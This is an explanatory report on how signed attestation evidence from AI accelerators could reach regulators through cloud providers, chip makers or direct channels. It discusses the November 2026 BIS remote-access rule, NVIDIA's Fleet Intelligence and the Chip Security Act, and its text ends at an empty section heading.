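# Cloud Providers as Intermediaries in Hardware-Attested Compute Reporting

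## What does it mean for a cloud provider to carry a chip's evidence to a regulator?

Hardware-attested compute reporting is a proposed way for governments to learn who uses large amounts of AI computing power. Companies train and run AI models on accelerators, specialised chips such as NVIDIA's H100, and recent accelerators can sign statements about their identity and the firmware they started with. A regulator that can check these signatures depends less on what companies tell it about their machines. But AI developers often rent their accelerators from a cloud provider, a firm that owns the hardware and sells the use of it. The signed statements then reach the regulator through the provider, and somebody has to decide what the provider may do with them. It could collect and check them, summarise them, or pass them on unread.

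Suppose a provider owns 20,000 accelerators, each about as powerful as an H100, and has registered them all with one regulator. Customer A, an AI developer, rents 12,000. Customer B rents 6,000 to serve finished models to the public, and Customer C rents 700. The provider keeps the other 1,300 as spares or for its own research team. A compute report on this fleet would list which chips were in use, where they were located, how long they were used, by which customer, and for what kind of work (such as training a model or answering queries with an existing one).

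A regulator can use some of these entries to calculate a customer's "compute budget". *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024), which argues for cloud providers as intermediaries in AI regulation, defines this as a cluster's computing power multiplied by the customer's time on it. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, so Customer A could perform roughly 10^26 operations in 100 days. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The budget is only an upper limit, since A may have left chips idle or trained many small models. It can still rule out some large training runs, since Customer C's 700 chips would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations.

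### Why governments want such reports

The most immediate reason is export control. US rules restrict the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but a company that cannot buy a chip may be able to rent one in a third country. The Commerce Department used to advise that selling computing capacity fell outside the rules because the seller ships nothing to the user, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An interim rule of November 2026 changes this. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that gives a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, or in certain other places, access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP, the measure of chip capability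 in those rules). That is about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Customer C is just below that threshold. If its parent company is in Shenzhen, the licence requirement could depend on whether C has 700 chips or 760, and counting the chips in the building cannot establish which number is right.

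Governments also want to see who is building the most capable models. Much of that work happens inside private firms, and Heim and colleagues worry that the firms' own reports will become less reliable as their incentives to hide things grow. Records of who used which hardware would also help investigators after an incident. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, argue more hopefully that a government able to see what chips are doing may have less need to keep them out of a country. They concede that the government might need extremely high confidence before relaxing any restrictions, and warn that a careless design could enable surveillance or leak trade secrets. States that distrust each other want to see even more, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) makes detecting undeclared large-scale use a goal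 in its own right.

None of this strictly requires cryptography, since a provider could fill in a form each month. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews such proposals and notes that they depend on the providers' cooperation. But the regulator has no independent reason to believe a form. *Beyond Training* (2026) separates monitoring, which informs a regulator of what happened, from verification, which gives it grounds to think that the monitoring is true. Signed evidence from chips is a form of verification.

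### One attestation from start to finish

In attestation, a device produces signed statements about itself, called evidence, so that a remote party can decide whether to trust it. The party that checks the evidence is called the verifier. Much of the design of NVIDIA's H100 GPU is proprietary, but Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed its attestation procedure in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, partly by intercepting calls in NVIDIA's software.

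At the factory, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each chip's fuses and signs a certificate that ties the matching public key to a genuine NVIDIA device.

*EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attestation then begins: the verifier sends the chip a nonce, which is a fresh random number. The chip has to include this number in what it signs, so a report recorded last month, when the firmware was still sound, will not pass for today's.

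The report consists mostly of measurements. A measurement of a piece of firmware is a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single bit. Gu and colleagues found that an H100's report contains 64 measurement records, which cover items such as firmware and configuration, and a block of data that identifies the driver and firmware versions.

The chip uses a second key, the attestation key, to sign the report and the nonce together. It derives this key at start-up from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware. The factory key signs a certificate for the attestation key, so a verifier can trace the report's signature back to the factory.

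The verifier then follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key to NVIDIA's root certificate. This is the root of trust, which the verifier has to accept without further proof. Three of the five certificates arrive through the driver, which an attacker may control, so the verifier replaces the root certificate it received with its own copy. It also checks with an NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any certificate in the chain. If the signature is valid and the nonce matches, the verifier fetches the reference values, which are the measurements that an untampered device with those versions should report, and compares them with the evidence one by one. The chip fails if any measurement doesn't match.

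NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the fields in a result, including whether the nonce matched, whether the measurements matched and which driver version the chip runs. For the regulator in the example, a good result means only that a particular registered chip is genuine and has the expected firmware. None of these steps involves the customer's name.

Assessments differ on how far this technology is from regulatory use. *Beyond Training* rates attestation for AI inference as near-term because the hardware features are already in production at several infrastructure providers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) holds that attestation on accelerators still needs research and development before a regulator or treaty body could rely on it. The two judgements are compatible, because a bank protecting its data on rented machines can accept weaknesses that would be unacceptable to a state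 looking for hidden training runs.

### Roles and patterns

The standard vocabulary comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues define roles but do not specify protocols in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334). The attester produces evidence. The verifier appraises it and issues an attestation result, and the relying party acts on that result. An endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches for the device's ability to measure and sign properly. The manufacturer usually also supplies the reference values, though the RFC defines this as a separate role.

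In the example, the accelerator is the attester, the regulator is the relying party and NVIDIA is the endorser. The verifier could be NVIDIA, the provider or the regulator itself, since the RFC allows one entity to hold several roles.

The RFC has no role at all for a courier. It treats forwarding as something that any party may do with data it does not interpret. So a cloud provider that merely carries evidence is, in these terms, nobody in particular, while a provider that checks the evidence and sends the regulator its conclusion is a verifier. People use the phrase "through the provider" for both. (There is a further trap in the word "verifier". Heim and colleagues also want cloud providers to be verifiers, but they mean firms that check their customers' identities and compare declared work with actual usage. A provider could do all of that and never appraise a single piece of chip evidence.)

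Chips also rarely attest alone. Gu and colleagues tested a machine with eight H100s, and at eight per server, the fleet of 20,000 fills 2,500 servers. The RFC calls such a server a composite device, in which a lead attester collects evidence from the other parts and sends it to the verifier. Often the processor has to attest too. The customer's software may run in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts and isolates from the provider's software. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that a full check then requires one signed statement about that virtual machine and another from the accelerator. Intel describes an arrangement in which its own service verifies the processor and NVIDIA's independently verifies the accelerator.

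Birkholz and colleagues describe two patterns for conveying evidence and results. In the passport pattern, the attester sends its evidence to a verifier, receives a signed result, and presents it to the relying party, much as a traveller shows a border guard a passport rather than a birth certificate. In the background-check pattern, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it unread to a verifier and waits for the result, like an employer who calls an applicant's university.

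The passport pattern is less work for a regulator, which needs to trust only the verifier's key and never has to handle firmware details. But the regulator cannot redo the appraisal. Under the background-check pattern, the regulator receives the evidence itself. If it keeps a copy, it could reappraise that evidence a year later, when someone discovers a vulnerability in a firmware version that was previously accepted. But it would then also hold a list of which machines run which firmware, and the RFC warns that such information helps attackers choose targets.

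The patterns also differ on timing, because the holder of a passport can show the same one repeatedly. A nonce from the verifier assures the verifier that the evidence is recent, but a regulator that wants the same assurance about the result needs a nonce or a trustworthy timestamp of its own. A matching nonce proves only that the chip signed after the nonce existed. The measurements it signed may be older, for instance from the last start-up. A compute report also covers periods of time, and a daily challenge to each of the 20,000 chips would make 600,000 exchanges in a thirty-day month and still leave the hours between challenges uncovered.

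Reporting also fits both patterns awkwardly because an accelerator that sends the regulator nothing goes on computing for Customer C. In the RFC's use cases, the relying party distrusts the device by default, and the device must attest to get something, such as entry to a network or a key to confidential data. The regulator can detect missing evidence only by checking what it receives against the register of 20,000 chips, so it would not notice the absence of a chip that the provider never registered.

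### Three routes to the regulator

On the *provider-mediated route*, the cloud provider collects the evidence and passes it, or a summary, to the regulator. On the *direct route*, only the regulator or its verifier can read the evidence, even if the provider's network carries it. On the *vendor-mediated route*, the evidence goes to the chip maker's service, and the regulator gets access to the results.

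Evidence from one of Customer C's 700 chips can reach the regulator by a provider-mediated, direct or vendor-mediated route. On the provider-mediated route, the provider's management software challenges the chip and stores the signed report. At the end of the month, the provider files a table with a line for Customer C, with or without the signed reports attached. On the direct route, the regulator's verifier issues the nonce, software next to the chip encrypts the signed report with the regulator's public key, and the provider's routers carry the encrypted report, which the provider cannot read. On the vendor-mediated route, the report goes to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, the service looks up the reference values and returns a signed result. The regulator gets this result from NVIDIA or from whoever requested it.

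Each route settles who transports the evidence, who can read it and who judges it, and these are separate decisions.

| Route | Who transports | Who can read | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-mediated, summary only | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Provider-mediated, signed evidence attached | Provider | Provider and regulator | Regulator or its verifier |
| Direct | Provider's network | Regulator or its verifier | Regulator or its verifier |
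| Vendor-mediated | Provider's network, then the chip maker | Chip maker, and the provider unless encryption prevents it | Chip maker |

A signature stops the carrier from altering evidence, and encryption stops it from reading the evidence. The RFC requires end-to-end protection against alteration and replay, but lists end-to-end encryption among the additional properties that a system often needs. Neither signatures nor encryption can make the carrier deliver the evidence. Gu et al. and Schambach et al. both leave denial of service out of their threat models, reasoning that whoever controls the host machine can always cause it. The provider can therefore withhold evidence on every route in the table, and it can also file genuine evidence under the wrong customer's name.

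Judging the evidence is the easiest of these functions to move to another party. NVIDIA offers a local verifier as well as its remote service, and its reference values are on a public server that anyone can query, as the IETF's wiki shows. A regulator could therefore let the provider deliver all the evidence and still judge it itself. If it accepts only a summary, it can't check the signatures behind it and has to trust it as it would an ordinary company filing. Even a regulator that judges the evidence itself still has to accept NVIDIA's root certificate and reference values. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) makes the general point that attestation shifts trust to the maker's endorsements and the verifier's independence. In the example, that independence is in doubt whenever the provider judges the evidence, because it would be assessing its own machines and reporting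 on customers who pay it.

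## How does evidence about AI chips reach regulators today?

As of December 2026, the US government learns who uses AI chips mainly from what companies tell it. Its newest export rule requires chip suppliers to question the data centres they sell to and, for some sales, to file monthly reports. NVIDIA runs a monitoring programme in which chips sign evidence, and it has announced that many foreign cloud companies will have to join. But that evidence goes to NVIDIA, and it is unclear how much of it a regulator will see.

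### The rule on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued the rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. In its announcement, BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), renting chips to Chinese companies helped make Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand leading importers of the most advanced chips.

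The new section 744.24 of the export regulations addresses chip rental by controlling the supply of chips. It requires a licence for anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips with "knowledge" that they are going to a data centre over the limit of 12 million TPP. The limit applies to customers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, referred to here as restricted customers.

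To find a chip's TPP, multiply its peak speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so:

TPP of one H100 ≈ 1,000 × 16 = 16,000

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

(With NVIDIA's more exact speed of 989 trillion, the answer is 758.) A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) lists the H200, a close relative of the H100, as an example of a chip with a TPP below 21,000. A customer would therefore need at least 572 H200s to cross the threshold, but fewer chips if they were faster.

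TPP measures speed, and the threshold doesn't account for how long the chips are used. The rule is aimed at large clusters, so a restricted customer can avoid it by running a smaller cluster for longer. A customer with 800 H100s is over the limit from the first day, while one with 700 stays under it however long it runs them, even for the more than four years it would need to reach 10^26 operations.

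Splitting a cluster between buildings doesn't avoid the limit, because the rule adds together "linked data centres" that operate as one pool. It is less clear which customers to add together. National Law Review (2026) describes a limit on access for "a company", while Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) refers to "companies". If each restricted customer counts separately, Customer C's 700 chips are below the limit. If the data centre has to add up all its restricted customers, a second restricted customer with 100 chips would put the total over the limit. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists how aggregation works among the issues companies should consider commenting on. BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027.

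The duty also continues after delivery. If a foreign data centre later starts serving restricted customers above the limit with its existing chips, its owner or operator must get authorisation. Data centres that were already doing so before the rule have 90 days from its effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

### What the data centre tells its supplier

Suppose the provider with 20,000 accelerators is in Malaysia, Customer C's parent company is in Shenzhen, and the provider wants to buy more chips. Under a note to section 744.24 quoted by Holland & Knight, the supplier must "obtain and be able to provide sufficient information" about the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether people or companies in the restricted places directly or indirectly own or control any of them. So Customer C tells the provider who owns it, the provider tells the supplier,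 and the supplier keeps a record in case BIS asks. This is a provider-mediated route with the supplier as an extra intermediary, and it doesn't require anyone to produce a signature from a chip.

A provider may also have to ask about its customers' clients. According to Holland & Knight, BIS explains in the rule's preamble that access "for" a restricted company includes access for an unrestricted customer that trains models for that company or provides models to it. If Customer A is a Singaporean developer with a client in Beijing, the provider would have to find out about the client.

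Lawyers differ on what happens when the data centre can't or won't answer. National Law Review treats missing information as a red flag, which the supplier must resolve before it goes ahead. Holland & Knight take the note to mean that BIS will presume the supplier has knowledge, which triggers the licence requirement. A supplier could perhaps resolve a red flag using other sources, but a presumption would be much harder to overcome. On either reading, a data centre that still wants chips is worse off if it doesn't answer. This is an advantage over today's chip evidence, because a chip that stops reporting can keep computing.

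The rule is less effective against false answers than against missing ones. If the provider falsely writes that Customer C belongs to a family in Johor, the supplier has the information it asked for and no red flag.

A data centre that now answers honestly about its customers may be creating evidence against itself, because BIS maintains that its restrictions have covered some of this renting since 2023. BIS considers a shipment to have already been "for" a restricted company if that company was to be the remote user of more than half of the data centre's computing power, and it advises firms in violation to disclose this themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "contestable".

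A separate part of the rule creates the nearest thing to regular reporting. Advanced chips now need a licence to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. (Holland & Knight add the United Arab Emirates, with an exception of its own.) The requirement for the five countries falls away if the buyer or end user has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, provided that the supplier files a report by the first business day of the following month. According to National Law Review, the report must cover:

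- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the destination and any additional end users
- the product's name, stock code and export classification
- its TPP, the quantity and the date

If the provider in Malaysia has an American parent, BIS would learn from such a report that the provider bought, say, 2,000 chips in March. The list includes a quantity but no serial numbers, so BIS could not match the report to particular chips. The report also describes a sale and contains little information about who rents the chips over the following years.

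One further filing concerns what the chips do. Section 744.24 exempts computing power that serves only a commercial recommender system, which ranks products or content for users, but a company that relies on this exemption has to submit a report to BIS. This is a claim about workload, and the same chips could train a language model overnight. (National Law Review's summary of the rule does contain the word "attestation", but there it refers to chip factories vouching for the characteristics of the chips they make.)

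### Earlier proposals and the missing statute

The US government has tried to get this kind of information before. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. In September 2024, under the 2023 executive order, BIS proposed quarterly reports from companies that develop the largest models or own the largest clusters. Both proposals relied on companies' own statements. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November rule formally rescinds it.

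The November rule may also have a weak legal foundation. WilmerHale notes that BIS had campaigned for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new statute to control remote access. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the House has passed this bill, which would let the Commerce Department license remote access itself where it sees a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. NVIDIA now encourages Congress to give the rule a statutory basis, although in July it warned that the proposal could have "a material impact on our business", as The Standard reports.

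### Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA introduced Fleet Intelligence, a free service for operators of large numbers of GPUs, in 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. The service is mostly used for routine monitoring. According to NVIDIA, the operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each GPU server. The agent reads data about the server, its GPUs and their network connections, and streams it to NVIDIA's cloud, where the operator can see which chips are idle, overheating or about to fail.

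The agent also obtains signed measurements from each GPU for attestation, once a day or on demand. It sends them to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, which returns a pass or a fail to Fleet Intelligence. The operator sees the result on a dashboard and can download it as part of a report. In the IETF's terminology, NVIDIA is the endorser, the reference value provider and the verifier.

Fleet Intelligence attests only Blackwell and Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's two newest generations of chips. It can monitor the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but does not attest it, even though an H100 can sign evidence. If the 20,000 accelerators in the example are H100s, NVIDIA would receive their temperatures every few moments but no signed measurements.

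The signatures also cover only a small part of the data. NVIDIA describes them for measurements of a GPU's firmware and configuration. A program on the operator's machine sends the utilisation figures without a signature, though these figures would help a regulator estimate how much of a compute budget a customer used.

A pass also doesn't establish where the chip is. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, NVIDIA's software estimates location from GPU data and network delay. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets a reply within a 4-millisecond round trip, whatever replied is at most 400 kilometres away. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds. An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make the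 signal travel faster.

Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that cloud companies in Southeast Asia at first had to join Fleet Intelligence to become official NVIDIA Cloud Partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require all neoclouds outside the United States to use the software. Neoclouds are smaller companies that mainly rent out AI chips, unlike hyperscalers, the very large general cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the stated aim is to combat smuggling and that NVIDIA will also continue to inspect customers' sites.

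NVIDIA claims that the software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That would be five times the size of the example fleet, but Trading Center's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* notes that NVIDIA gave no total for comparison. NVIDIA says it runs hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud, so 100,000 can't be a large share of all GPUs in use. It is also unknown how many of the 100,000 are Hopper chips, which the service doesn't attest.

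TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that NVIDIA gave neither a starting date for the requirement nor the method for checking locations in an audit. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that NVIDIA has not disclosed enforcement procedures or penalties for companies that fail to comply.

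The accounts differ on who will show the evidence to the government. TechRadar reports that NVIDIA verifies the chips' identities and locations during BIS inspections, which would be a vendor-mediated route. TecnoAndroid reports that the software lets customers demonstrate these things to BIS themselves, which would be closer to the passport pattern, in which the neocloud collects a result from NVIDIA and decides when to present it. Tom's Hardware reported before the announcement that NVIDIA did not automatically receive location data from every customer that used the software. That would fit TecnoAndroid's account, but the new requirement may have changed what NVIDIA receives.

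Current practice, then, looks roughly like this:

| Information | From | To | Signed by the chip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre's customers and their owners | Data centre | Chip supplier, which keeps records for BIS | No |
| Sales to US-owned firms in five countries | Chip supplier | BIS | No |
| Claim that chips serve only a recommender system | Company relying on the exemption | BIS | No |
| Measurements of firmware and configuration | Agent on the operator's server | NVIDIA | Yes, on Blackwell and Vera Rubin |
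| Utilisation and condition of chips | Agent on the operator's server | NVIDIA | No |
| Identity and location of chips in an audit | Neocloud or NVIDIA | BIS | Undisclosed |

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon turn part of this private arrangement into law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a mechanism for location tracking or inventory monitoring on exported advanced AI chips. According to The Standard, chip makers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill. He was the last congressional leader whose approval was needed. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, but it has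 passed one every year for half a century.

It is hard to predict how much signed evidence the act would produce, because its drafts have gone back and forth on this. The first version, Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have required location verification on the chips within 180 days. Two months later, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) listed several acceptable mechanisms. One was a location check in which a trusted server sends signals to the chip and times the replies. Periodic on-site audits would also qualify, as would a US-headquartered company's periodic certification that it could account for all its chips, if the Commerce Secretary found that the company kept them under secure control.

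The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026 by 42 votes to 0. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), that version did not make location tracking compulsory and let companies count their existing security practices toward compliance. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relies on a release from the House select committee on China, describes location verification as a key provision. The phrase "location tracking or inventory monitoring" in Eastland's account is consistent with both. If the Commerce Department accepts inventories and certificates, the act could greatly increase paperwork without producing any more cryptographically signed evidence from chips.

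A certification option of that kind would suit the American hyperscalers, which could vouch for their own chips. It would also continue the pattern so far, in which American institutions ask for attestation from foreigners rather than American firms. Under the November rule, suppliers can ship to US-owned firms in the five countries without a licence if they file a monthly form, and NVIDIA's software requirement applies only to neoclouds outside the United States.

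NVIDIA has shifted rather suddenly toward supporting chip tracking. Eastland reports that an industry group NVIDIA belongs to had described tracking as untested and possibly infeasible. But in prepared testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, offered Fleet Intelligence as a way to detect and prevent diversion, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*. He also conceded that smugglers had taken computers with NVIDIA chips into China. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes him as saying this happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer".

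### What changes when the evidence goes to the chip maker

In the vendor-mediated route, the chip vendor judges the evidence instead of the cloud provider. NVIDIA checks the signature and holds the reference values, so a neocloud can't declare a GPU with altered firmware to be sound. This removes the conflict of interest that arises when a provider assesses its own machines.

NVIDIA can also compare operators with each other. Each chip has a unique key, so NVIDIA could notice if a GPU that one neocloud enrolled in Malaysia later appeared in another company's account. A regulator with a separate filing from each provider could make the same comparison only if the filings identified individual chips. Because NVIDIA signs a certificate for every chip at the factory, it could also, in principle, list the chips that have not enrolled. That list would help check completeness, meaning whether a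 report covers every chip and period it should.

At present, though, such a list would be nearly useless for finding smuggled chips, because most of the names left on it would be American companies and other customers with no duty to enrol. Huang's "customers' customers' customer" is also a problem, because NVIDIA often sells to server makers and may not know who ended up with a given chip. Serial numbers in the monthly reports to BIS would help close this gap, at least for the sales those reports cover.

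The provider has considerable control over the agent, which runs on the provider's own servers. It can leave the agent off some machines or stop it on others. NVIDIA has published the agent's source code so that operators can check what it collects. This is a sensible response to neoclouds that worry about surveillance, but operators can also change the code. An altered agent could not forge a GPU's signature, but it could misstate the utilisation figures. In its description of the service, NVIDIA mentions no check that a server is running the published version of the agent. If an agent stops reporting, the provider may have stopped it, or the server or network may simply have failed.

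Site inspections are a fallback, but they also depend on the customer's cooperation. Huang testified that NVIDIA's general counsel had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after NVIDIA could not carry out some of its inspections. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is under investigation for suspected diversion of chips and denies wrongdoing.

The greater weakness for the November rule is that Fleet Intelligence collects data about machines but not about tenants. Trading Center describes a hypothetical operator that rents a server to an authorised customer and later gives someone else access without moving the hardware. Every location check would return the same result. Likewise, if Customer C in the example expands from 700 chips to 800 and crosses the threshold, NVIDIA would see 20,000 genuine GPUs in Malaysia both before and after. The software was a response to smuggling and may prove useful against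 it. But Section 744.24 depends on who the customers are and who owns them, and BIS still has only the provider's statements about that, passed on by the supplier.

NVIDIA also has conflicts of interest as a verifier. The neoclouds it checks are its customers, and a finding of diversion could lose it a buyer and draw attention to its own part in the sale. It has fought export restrictions before. Eastland describes how it led a lobbying effort last year that got the Gain AI Act removed from the defence bill. The act would have given US companies priority access to advanced chips. NVIDIA announced the neocloud requirement the day before Huang was due to appear before House committees in private, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*. NVIDIA also has its own cloud, so some neoclouds would be sending utilisation figures to a possible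 competitor.

NVIDIA still has some reason to be diligent. It is subject to export law itself, and it can more easily keep selling in Southeast Asia if the US government believes that the chips stay there. It can also refuse to sell a foreign company the next generation of chips, which gives it leverage that few regulators have. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a server company that partners with NVIDIA, told Martin that if promising to use Fleet Intelligence would help his customers in the region get approval for GPUs, "by all means, we're going to do it".

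NVIDIA's commercial interest matters least for the signatures, since a regulator that obtained the evidence could recheck them itself. It matters more for judgements, such as whether forty servers that have stopped reporting have lost power or been shipped to Shenzhen, and whether to ask the neocloud about them or tell BIS. Under the Chip Security Act as The Standard describes it, the chip maker would have to report its suspicions and would also decide when something was suspicious.

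## Which facts can a chip sign, and which does only the provider know?

The November rule depends on who rents the chips, and neither a chip's signed evidence nor NVIDIA's monitoring data identifies the tenant. The cloud provider knows who the tenants are because it signed the contracts, which is the main reason to send compute reports through it. That reason is very strong for some entries in a report, but for others a chip's signature is better evidence than any statement from the provider. The provider may know a customer's legal owner only from what the customer told it.

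The entries in a report on the example fleet divide roughly like this:

| Entry | What the chip can sign today | What the provider has |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | Its identity, with a key from the factory | An inventory |
| Firmware state | Measurements of its firmware | Records of updates |
| Location | A reply that a distant server can time | The building and the rack |
| Hours used | Nothing | Invoices, sometimes utilisation figures |
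| Number of chips working together | Nothing | Server assignments and network settings |
| Type of workload | Nothing | An inference from power, traffic and utilisation |
| Customer account | Nothing | The contract and access logs |
| Customer's legal owner | Nothing | The customer's documents and public registers |

### What a signature covers

A regulator with a chip's signed report and NVIDIA's certificates can check the chip's identity and firmware without relying on the provider's word. The provider's inventory is still useful, mainly for chips that produce no signed reports, such as spares on a shelf.

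Location is a mixed case, because the chip only signs a reply, and a distant server has to time that reply to estimate how far away the chip is. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Samar Ansari's review of 20 proposed mechanisms, rates a software version of this check as near-term. It cites an estimate that the check would need several dozen reference servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. The check can't distinguish one building in Johor from another, so the regulator needs the provider or an inspector to establish which data centre a chip is in.

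"Hours used" can mean how long a customer had the chips or how much calculating the chips did in that time. Invoices show how long the customer had them, and Heim and colleagues call an estimate based on this the theoretical compute budget. For Customer A it came to about 10^26 operations in 100 days. An empirical budget also takes into account how busy the chips were. If A's chips averaged 34% of their peak speed, a figure that Heim and colleagues use in an example of their own, then:

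12,000 chips × 10^15 operations a second × 8.64 million seconds × 0.34 ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 operations

That is about a third of the threshold in the old executive order, so a regulator that wanted to know whether A had crossed it would need a trustworthy utilisation figure. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and power, but NVIDIA designed them for debugging and they don't resist tampering. Ansari concludes that secure metering on the chip still needs research, citing an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips have it. A programme that began today would finish in 2032 at the earliest. Even then, the chips would record how many operations they ran but not for whom.

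### The cluster and the contract

During training, an accelerator repeatedly exchanges partial results with others, through links inside its server and over the network beyond. This requires a destination for the data but not a count of all the accelerators taking part, and the accelerator's signed evidence doesn't include that count. An H100 in Customer A's cluster of 12,000 could produce the same measurements as an H100 alone in a laboratory.

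By counting valid reports, the regulator could establish a minimum number of chips, but not whether one customer is using them together. Evidence from 12,000 chips would look the same if twelve unrelated customers had rented 1,000 each, and none of them could train a very large model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* defines large-scale use as the amount of computation that thousands of high-end chips can do over multiple months. It is therefore a property of a group of chips, and the group depends on how the provider has allocated and connected them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes to monitor the whole cluster at the data centre's connection to the outside world, rather than each accelerator or server. This would let the regulator observe the chips as a group, but somebody would have to install the equipment on the provider's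 premises.

A chip is even less able to measure the contract. Even if software on the server added a customer's name to the data the chip signs, the signature would prove only that somebody had entered the name.

### What the provider can observe

Suppose Customer C has just ordered its 700 accelerators. The provider's sales team agrees a price and opens an account. The scheduler, the software that allocates hardware, finds 87 whole servers and half of another. On the shared server, the hypervisor, which divides a physical machine into virtual machines, gives C four of the eight accelerators. The provider sets its network switches so that C's servers can exchange data with each other but not with A's. The billing system then counts the hours, and the access logs record the time and internet address of each login by C's staff.

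Heim and colleagues found that providers already collect most of this information to bill customers and maintain their machines. Their interviews with six commercial providers, large and small, showed that providers often use data about servers and clusters to understand what customers are running. Switch settings are especially useful because they show which servers can communicate, and two servers that can't are very unlikely to be working on the same training run.

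Providers can observe less of a customer's work when they offer more privacy. Customers who rent "bare metal" servers run all the software themselves, without the provider's hypervisor. Heim and colleagues note that the provider then has difficulty measuring how busy each accelerator is, although it still controls the network and can measure power. A confidential virtual machine also prevents the provider from reading the customer's data in memory. On the H100, attestation is part of the same confidential computing package, so turning it on gives the regulator better evidence about the chip but reduces what the provider can report about the work.

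The provider usually has to infer the type of workload. Large training runs tend to keep thousands of accelerators at a fairly constant load, with heavy traffic between servers and little to the internet. When a finished model is served to the public, the load rises and falls with demand. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, using standard chip readings such as power draw, temperature and memory use. They also tested many ways of disguising training, and accuracy fell considerably in the hardest cases.

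Errors matter more in regulation than in research. Heim and colleagues worry that even a 5% error rate may be too high when the result is a report to the authorities. Customer B's 6,000 chips fill 750 servers, so at that rate a single check of each server would wrongly label about 38 of them as training. The provider could presumably correct most of these errors by looking at the servers together or by asking B, but a regulator with only the readings would find this harder.

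### The provider as intermediary

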